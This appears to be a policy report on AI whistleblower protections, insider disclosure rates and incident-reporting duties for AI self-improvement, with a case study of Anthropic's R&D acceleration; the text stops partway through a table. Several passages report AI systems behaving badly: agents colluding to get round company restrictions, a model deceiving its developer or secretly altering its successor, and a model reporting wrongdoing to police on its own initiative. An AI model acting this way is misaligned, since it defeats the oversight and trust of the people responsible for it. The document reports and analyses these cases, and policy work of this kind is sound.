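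Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the outcome would depend on the word "specific". Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A general warning that self-improving AI might escape human control could therefore go unprotected. The engineer would have a better case with evidence that this particular model had rewritten the tests that decide whether its successor is safe, and that no one had looked at the results.

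The company might reply that it had responded to the danger. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, wants Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by AIWI and the think tank CARMA, argues that whistleblowers would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, which no comparable law demands. The engineer would not have to prove either point outright, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the conduct is a violation. But a company could still cite a monitoring tool or a committee meeting as its response, and courts might take years to settle what "appropriately" means.

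The federal bill would protect contractors better than California law does, but it would still leave out some outside evaluators. These evaluators often test a model through an unpaid partnership between their own organisation and the developer. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower, so it would not stop the developer from cutting off an unpaid evaluator's access. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with written permission to use a non-public system.

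Going to the press carries the greatest legal risk in the United States. AIWI's own advice on it is divided. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) advises against asking for protection of public disclosures because it would be unprecedented in the United States. An analysis by Ganz, Koch, Gitau and Sayidali from the same month recommends such protection where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent. The second position seems better suited to self-improvement. If the conduct is legal, the authority that receives the engineer's report may have no power to stop it, and publicity may be the only pressure on the company.

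### What a stronger law would include

Ganz and Koch's guide would protect anyone whose belief a person with similar expertise could reasonably hold, even if it later proves wrong. An engineer often sees only part of a project and may not know whether someone on another team is reviewing the training. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The experts' answers could show the engineer that the worry is mistaken or provide evidence that it is reasonable.

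They also want explicit protection for "duty speech", meaning a report that is part of someone's job. Safety researchers raise concerns every week, so an employer could argue that a researcher who did so was just working, not blowing the whistle. Section 1102.5 already rules out this argument in California, but the federal bill does not mention it. Gitau and colleagues would also protect staff who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal, so that an engineer could decline to start a forbidden training run rather than only report it afterwards.

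Anonymity is harder to provide. Ganz and Koch recommend an internal channel that is independent of executives and company lawyers, preferably under the board, and a way to report anonymously to public authorities. But if only six people know about a secret training run, the company can probably work out which of them talked. The law would then have to protect someone whose name the company has guessed, so the guide also covers people whom the employer only suspects of being whistleblowers.

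Proving retaliation can be difficult even when the timing looks suspicious. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and gave another reason, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. California already presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report under section 1102.5, and AIWI wants the same presumption in federal law. The employer could still rebut it with evidence of another motive.

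The value of double back pay depends on whether it includes equity, which courts have not settled. The median pay of an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. If an engineer on that pay received half of it in equity and spent a year out of work, double back pay would be about $557,000 if a court counted only salary and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. Neither sum would replace $2 million in vested equity like Kokotajlo's, though a court might award that separately as damages. AIWI wants the law to mention equity explicitly.

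Many employees also depend on their employer for a visa, and could lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is pending. Delays would affect other whistleblowers too, because the federal bill would let employees go to court only after the Labor Department had gone 180 days without a final decision. In the earlier illustrative timeline, two more generations of models would be ready by then. AIWI therefore wants courts to be able to keep a whistleblower in the job while the case continues.

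Even an unenforceable gag clause can silence people who don't know it is unenforceable or who fear a lawsuit. The federal bill would help them only after they had reported a violation. Since the 2008 financial crisis, securities regulators have had a stronger rule, which makes it an offence to impede a report, including by contract. Sayidali and colleagues mention one case that ended in an $18 million penalty. They want a similar rule for the whole AI industry.

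Rewards play a small part in AIWI's advice, and the federal bill offers none. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to a large penalty. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, at most about six months' pay for the Anthropic engineer. A reward large enough to make up for a lost career would have to come from much larger fines or a separate fund. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers receive their unvested shares early, which would both compensate them and encourage reporting.

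### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

Employers have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods secret. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor without penalty. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act limits this risk by protecting only disclosures made to the government or within the company. The labour-law blog OnLabor judges the Act better than SB 53, partly because it covers more people and more kinds of report while still safeguarding employers' interests. Federal law already gives immunity to people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But that immunity, too, covers only suspected violations, so it might not help an engineer who reports a lawful danger.

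A report about self-improvement could be unusually sensitive because the evidence may include the training method itself. If a foreign intelligence service obtained the report from a poorly secured government office, it could speed up the process that the engineer hoped to slow. This is a good reason to require secure channels and limit what reports contain. An engineer can usually use dates, access records and internal messages to show that nobody reviewed a run, without handing over code or model weights. AIWI would also exclude classified information from any protection for public disclosures.

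Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* raises a related concern about a House proposal for AI incident reporting with whistleblower protections at the Defense Department. Contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if those models became subject to broad vulnerability reporting. This objection has some force where sharing is voluntary, but less where the law compels the company to give inspectors access.

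False alarms are the more serious drawback of broader protection. In the earlier invented example, 20 per cent of companies were breaking the rule, and insiders reported 30 per cent of violations. A report raised the probability of a violation to 88 per cent because only 1 per cent of innocent companies were reported. If broader protection raised the share of innocent companies reported to 10 per cent but brought in no more true reports, that probability would fall to 43 per cent. If it raised the share of violations reported to 60 per cent as well, the probability after a report would be 60 per cent. The absence of a report would then be slightly more reassuring, lowering the probability to 10 per cent instead of 15.

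The value of that exchange depends on how easily an authority can check a report. Protecting a whistleblower does not oblige anyone to believe the report or punish the company, and Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill would require companies only to refrain from retaliation. An official who can read training logs might dismiss a mistaken report in a day, but one who cannot may ignore a correct report, so Ganz and Koch want every receiving agency to have technical experts at hand. They also think that having an agency with the power to act is as important as the protection itself. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek fines from a developer but grants no power to halt a training run.

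## How often do insiders expose hidden wrongdoing, and does it deter?

An employee with good legal protection may still keep quiet. The best evidence on how often people speak up comes from corporate fraud, where the people who break the rule also control the records, as they do with secret self-improvement. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credit a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

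In 152 cases, someone other than the company's board or managers exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10.5 per cent and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 per cent. Employees' true share could be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off the journalists who got the credit.

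In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee's name became known, the employee claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result of speaking out. In 45 per cent of all employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

Financial rewards seem to have made a large difference. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other industry characteristics. They found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of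 2002 had any effect, although their data covered only the law's first few years. If the same holds in AI, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which offers protection but no reward, may bring forward fewer people than its sponsors hope.

### The SEC's reward programme

The SEC runs the best-known reward programme for reports of corporate wrongdoing. It had awarded more than $2.2 billion by late 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). The yearly totals vary widely. In the 2024 fiscal year it awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, two of whom shared about $98 million. In 2025 it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people. In the year to September 2026 it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). The average award that year was about $2.4 million, more than four years' pay for the Anthropic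 engineer in the earlier example.

A potential whistleblower cannot count on such a sum. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that the agency denied awards to 275 people that year, so only about one claimant in seven succeeded. The agency denied all 24 claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

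Rewards also create work for the authority that offers them. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, about 12,000 of them from two people. An AI authority would need enough staff to sort through the tips and enough income from penalties to pay for the good ones. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in its latest fiscal year, more than a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. These figures don't measure how many frauds the rewards prevented, or how many would have come to light without them.

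### Frauds that stay hidden

Frauds that nobody exposed cannot be counted directly, so *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates their number using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. From late 2001, its former clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for similar frauds. If these companies had been no more likely than others to commit fraud before the scandal, any extra frauds found among them were ones that normal scrutiny would have missed.

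If investigators found old frauds at 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients, which faced intense scrutiny, and at 1 per cent of other companies, then normal scrutiny would catch at most one fraud in three. The share would be lower if the intense scrutiny also missed some. The study estimates that normal scrutiny catches 33 per cent of frauds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. On that basis, about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, because companies almost always settle such cases before a court can decide whether they intended to deceive anyone.

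Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose roughly 5 or 6 per cent of all frauds, since a third of frauds come to light and employees are responsible for about a sixth of those discoveries. In the invented example in earlier sections, insiders reported 30 per cent of violations. If they reported only 5 per cent, an authority that initially saw a 20 per cent chance that a company was in violation should lower that estimate only to about 19 per cent after receiving no report. The fine needed to deter the frontier developer in the earlier table would rise from $133 billion to $800 billion.

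Self-improvement might be harder to hide than fraud. A few people in a finance department can falsify accounts, but building a frontier model has so far taken hundreds.

### Whether exposure deters others

In February 2008 the public learned that Heinrich Kieber, a former employee of LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, had passed the bank's customer records to the German authorities. It was the first leak of this kind from a bank in a tax haven. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2021) examined how banks' share prices and customers' deposits changed afterwards. Swiss banks with known links to tax evasion lost 2.2 per cent of their market value in four days, and the banks most deeply involved lost the most (Tax Observatory, *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing*). Deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10 per cent compared with deposits in other countries (Max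 Planck Society, *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing*).

A more likely explanation for this than bad publicity alone is that tax evaders and their bankers realised an employee anywhere could copy the files. The EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* notes that other news stories about tax evasion did not move share prices in the same way. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects, presumably because people had already adjusted to the risk.

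The fall in deposits does not prove that the customers began to pay their taxes, since some may have hidden the money elsewhere. An AI company might likewise respond to a leak at a competitor by telling fewer people about its own project. AI companies already know that their employees talk to journalists, so a leak about self-improvement would probably surprise them less than Kieber's leak surprised the bankers.

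Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) uses whistleblower complaints to the US government to study how companies behave after an employee complains. Compared with similar companies, those with complaints became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. The two groups may still differ in ways that matching does not remove. The result also covers only companies that had already faced an allegation, so it does not show whether whistleblowing deters a first violation, which may be the one that matters for AI self-improvement.

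A fall in share price can add to the deterrent. In the study of 216 frauds, share prices fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around exposure, four times the fall assumed in the earlier example of a developer. But investors might treat news of secret self-improvement as a reason to buy.

### How many people have to keep the secret

Suppose that *n* people know about a violation and that each will disclose it with probability *q*, whatever the others do. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore

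1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1 per cent chance (*q*) of exposing it, a secret shared by 300 people has about a 95 per cent chance of coming out, compared with about 10 per cent for one shared by 10 people.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the people whom AI companies named as contributors to their models. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and 287 contributors in all, excluding staff at its partner Microsoft. Google DeepMind listed 712 core contributors to Gemini and 1,254 in all. The companies define these categories differently, and both lists probably omit people who could report some violations, such as data-centre staff.

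Nobody has measured *q* for AI companies. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a comparable figure from three exposed secrets: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate, the one most favourable to conspirators, was about four leaks a year for every million people involved. He calculated that even at that rate, a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people would probably have been exposed within four years.

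The table applies three possible values of *q* to the size of each group. The 10-person project is hypothetical.

| People who know | Chance of a leak if *q* is 1% | If *q* is 0.1% | At Grimes's lowest rate, over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (small secret project) | 10% | 1% | 0.004% |
| 85 (GPT-4, core) | 57% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 287 (GPT-4, all) | 94% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 712 (Gemini, core) | 99.9% | 51% | 0.3% |
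| 1,254 (Gemini, all) | Over 99.9% | 71% | 0.5% |

At Grimes's lowest rate, a secret kept by a group as large as Gemini's full list would have only a 5 per cent chance of exposure within ten years. That rate is probably too low for AI companies. For the surveillance programme, Grimes counted about 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole staff, though many of them would have known nothing about it, which lowers the estimate. Intelligence officers who leak also risk prison, whereas AI researchers move freely between competing companies and often discuss their work with friends elsewhere.

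The chance of disclosure also depends on how long the wrongdoing lasts. If *q*, each person's chance of disclosing it, is 1 per cent a year, the chance that at least one of 300 people discloses a forbidden 90-day training run before it ends is about 52 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a run that lasts a year.

### Why employees do not decide independently

The formula assumes that everyone counted in *n* knows about the violation. A company can reduce the number who know by compartmentalising the work, so that each team sees only its own part. Three hundred people might prepare data, maintain chips and write training code while only ten know that no person reviews the model's decisions. In that case *n* is 10 rather than 300, and the chance of disclosure falls from 95 to 10 per cent.

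It also assumes that each person's decision to disclose is independent of everyone else's. But colleagues often have the same managers, own shares in the same company and believe in the same mission. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody on the team will ever disclose, and an even chance that each member independently has a 2 per cent probability of disclosing. The average *q* is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a disclosure among 300 people falls to about 50 per cent. Hiring more people could not raise it above 50 per cent, because a team of the first kind stays silent at any size. People in large groups may also be less likely to report a problem because each can assume that somebody else will.

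Baker and colleagues suggest ways to overcome some of these obstacles. An inspecting authority could require a developer to send its relevant staff, one at a time, on regular visits to a secure office nearby. If every visit lasted the same time, the company could not tell who had reported something. During the visit, employees could check the company's official declarations against what they knew of their own work, which might reveal a violation that no single employee had recognised. To discourage false allegations, the authority could pay rewards only for those it had confirmed independently. They concede that enough compartmentalisation and loyalty might still make such a programme fail.

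### Fewer witnesses as research becomes automated

Baker and colleagues warn that automation could make whistleblowing less effective by reducing the number of people needed to develop AI. This is especially serious for a limit on self-improvement, because the forbidden activity itself reduces the number of witnesses. Hundreds of people may know how a company makes its decisions when staff run experiments with AI assistance, but a model that designs and trains its successor unaided does not need the cooperation of anyone who might object. If each of 300 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one will is 95 per cent. With a team of ten, each person would need a 26 per cent chance to match that.

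Baker and colleagues expect that companies that automate their research may still need leaders, people to build and maintain data centres, and staff to oversee how AI is used. Those who build a hidden data centre could reveal that it exists, but they would not know whether a person or a model had designed the training run inside it. The researchers whose work had been automated would be better witnesses, since they would know that nobody had asked them to review the latest model. The company could weaken this evidence by first moving them to other projects.

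A legal requirement for human oversight could preserve some witnesses. If the law required a developer to name, say, 40 people who must review each stage of a training run, those people would notice if the reviews stopped. With a *q* of 1 per cent, there would be a 33 per cent chance that at least one of them told the authority. The reviewers would also need access to the work itself, since someone who approves a summary written by the model may not notice what it leaves out.

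### AI systems that report violations

If AI systems replace the human witnesses, they might also take over the reporting. Baker and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. They also point out that someone could get round this by removing the behaviour or never training it in. But that person would then know about the violation and could become a whistleblower, so the proposal may preserve at least one human witness even if the models never report anything.

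In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report wrongdoing to the media or law enforcement in tests that gave it evidence of serious misconduct, access to email and an instruction to act boldly. The company advised users to be careful with instructions that invite such initiative. The tests were artificial, and models might behave differently when the evidence is ambiguous or concerns the training of their own successor.

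A thousand copies of a model would not be independent witnesses, because they have the same weights. If one copy fails to recognise a violation, the others probably will too. In July, agents at OpenAI worked together to get round the company's restrictions, which suggests that AI systems may also help one another evade oversight instead of reporting violations.

False reports could also overwhelm an authority. If one developer's agents completed a million tasks a month and wrongly reported one in 10,000, they would generate 100 false reports a month. Competitors might try to provoke more by planting misleading documents where the agents would read them. An agent making a genuine report without advice from a lawyer or an experienced colleague could also send trade secrets to the wrong recipient.

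The most fundamental objection is that a model that contacts the police on its own initiative acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, which is what many supporters of a limit fear from AI systems. As a compromise, the model could record its concern in a log that an inspector can read and the developer cannot alter. The model would not have to decide whom to contact, and a person would judge whether the concern had substance. But someone would have to verify that the log is complete and that the developer has not trained the model to withhold concerns, which would bring back some of the technical inspection that whistleblowing was supposed to make unnecessary.

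### What insiders disclosed in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views by the following day (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

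Coxon had worked where an employee might notice a model training its successor, but his accusation concerned the direction of two companies, not a particular training run. An official could not test it by asking for the records of a certain day. Hubinger, a senior colleague still at the company, agreed with the warning in a reply, which made it more credible but did not make it evidence of a violation.

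David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, led the writing of its safety reports for 12 product launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he described the company's culture as broken. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that releasing products and then fixing the problems, as OpenAI does, "guarantees periodic failures", and he cited a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wanted standards like those of the nuclear industry. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as being about culture rather than a missing rule.

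Robinson's criticism was more concrete than Coxon's because it described a working method and cited an incident. But it did not allege that OpenAI had let a model improve itself without supervision, and no law yet forbade that. Kieber had given the German authorities customer records that they could compare with tax returns, whereas Coxon and Robinson offered the public their professional judgement. Such judgement may persuade voters and legislators but is of little use to a prosecutor.

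OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was still improving its safety measures. Around the same time it delayed the release of a model over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The delay is weak evidence that Robinson's resignation changed anything, because a company may also delay a model when its own tests find a problem. Political pressure for limits on self-improvement also grew that autumn, but more than 1,300 AI company employees had already called for government action in July. The resignations probably added to the pressure, though nobody can say by how much.

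Resignations can also make later violations easier to hide. Suppose that 10 members of a 300-person team each have a 20 per cent chance of reporting a violation, and the other 290 each have a 0.3 per cent chance. The chance of at least one report is about 96 per cent. If those 10 resign in protest before the violation begins, that chance falls to 58 per cent.

Dismissals could have the same effect. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company has good reason to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but the dismissals may make colleagues less willing to report a violation, whether or not the allegations were true.

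## Must developers report that an AI is improving itself?

Coxon and Robinson decided for themselves whether to speak and what to reveal. An incident-reporting law instead requires the company to notify an authority by a fixed deadline, under threat of a fine. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the European Union had such laws for general-purpose models in July 2025, and China's concerned illegal content. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. Under the American and European laws, a model designing and training a better successor is not an incident unless someone is harmed or something else goes wrong.

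### What the laws require

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the statute as Kodama and Chen quote it, only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to report.

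New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, closely mirrors SB 53, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG notes one important addition, a yearly audit of each large developer by an independent third party. Neither of the other states provides for such an audit, which might reveal an incident that the company had failed to report.

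The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents if they have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports for the companies that signed it. Meta did not sign, so it has to show the European AI Office that it complies in some other adequate way.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
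|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; a catastrophe; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
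| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | | |
| | Death of a person | 10 days | | |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | | |

Only the European fine is large enough to matter to a frontier developer. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it could reach $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the Californian maximum.

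Suppose a model designs and trains a successor more capable than itself, with its developer's permission, and nobody is harmed. In California this is not a critical safety incident, because no one has died, no one has stolen the weights and the model has not deceived anybody. If the model had secretly altered its successor's design, the deception clause might apply, but only if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The result in New York would probably be the same. In the EU, the developer would have to report if the new model's weights left its systems, but not merely because the new model exists.

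A less prominent provision of SB 53 comes closest to such a duty. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A company that assessed the risk of letting a model build its successor would have to include that assessment. But the summaries are due only every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. If the model began work the day after the company submitted a summary, the state might hear nothing for 90 days. In the earlier illustrative timeline, the successor would by then be ready and starting on the next generation.

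European law has a similar partial safeguard. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used or will use more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission would therefore learn of a successor that large if it were intended for the European market. But the notice would concern the amount of computing power, so an official could not tell from it whether people or a model had designed the training run.

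### What the proposals would add

In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and his co-authors name three tasks that SB 53 leaves for California: strengthening its system for evaluating AI, ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and responding to recursive self-improvement. The state's proposals of November and December 2026 mainly concern self-improvement. The monthly safety reports in the Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cut the longest wait for information from three months to one. The act's cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement would also force each laboratory to account for how it uses its chips, which no law now requires.

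In Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would add government tracking, but the SAFE AI Act's discussion draft goes furthest. It would require tests before internal deployment, so government evaluators would learn of the successor in the example before it could start work on its own successor, even if nobody regarded its creation as an incident. The evaluators would still have to ask who designed the new AI.

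### Twelve times faster, or 1.4

Opponents of these laws complain that companies cannot tell what they have to report. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst kinds of state AI law and says the burdens such laws impose include "unclear reporting requirements". This complaint is weak for incidents that involve a death or a theft, but much stronger for self-improvement, where even specialists disagree about what to measure.

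The usual approach is to give a model research tasks and count how many it completes, but this method is becoming less useful. Anthropic's best tests of this kind had reached their ceiling by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with public models, reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

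Another approach is to measure how much faster research has become. But "faster" can refer to one researcher's work, the discovery of better training methods or the improvement of the models, and the speedups differ widely among the three. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

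Both figures could be right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. A company's AI capabilities depend on its training methods and on the computing power it uses for training. If the growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to

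√(labour × computing power)

Without more computing power for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of the desired speedup in progress, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work. She calls the figure very uncertain, but it is not far from what the staff said.

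A legal trigger has to specify which speed it refers to. By the same formula, a law that required a report once AI had doubled the speed of researchers' work would apply when the discovery of new methods had sped up by only about 40 per cent. A law based on how fast models improve would apply much later. Whether it applied would also depend on the data used, since METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

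### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic set itself a trigger of this kind in its safety policy. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Events over the following months are the best evidence so far of how well a developer reports on its own acceleration.

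On 14 August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026). Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's own systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but estimated the gain at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

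METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two". The public wording accurately described Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have led readers to think the company was further from its threshold than its own staff believed.

METR reviewed the report during an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The team took no payment. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, so they relied on the company's records of how those models performed.

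METR's main measurement, an index combining a model's scores on many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, METR estimated that the overall acceleration was a factor of about two, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the increase. AI systems could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

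Someone who saw only the company's released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic thought the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

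The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. A California regulator enforcing a cap on computing power would need similar accounts of how that power is used.

Anthropic's position changed within days. In a share prospectus at the start of November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read them as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, the company wrote in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold. The next day, in an amended prospectus, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected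 from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

It is unclear how far METR's findings prompted this announcement, because the company had already warned investors that it was close. But the company made its most definite admission in a document where it could be sued for misleading readers, a greater legal risk than it had faced with the August safety report.

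METR's earlier reviews did not give outsiders enough access to make their own measurement, as the long visit did. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small survey of its staff. METR could not supply a better estimate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked in October from the company's internal report alone, under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. The company did not use the veto or redact anything.

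Even after that visit, the public had to rely on METR's word, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR was open about all this, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have needed to worry about losing access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

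Anthropic volunteered for this scrutiny, and METR called its access unprecedented, so this is probably one of the better examples of self-reporting. A developer that gave outsiders no access could have published the August sentence and disclosed nothing more.

### A duty that would cover the successor

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power and dams, and identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make. The table applies these choices to AI self-improvement. Its last column shows one workable combination, which Wei and Heim did not propose.

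| Choice | Options | A possible answer for self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from mistakes, or holding companies responsible | Both, through separate channels |
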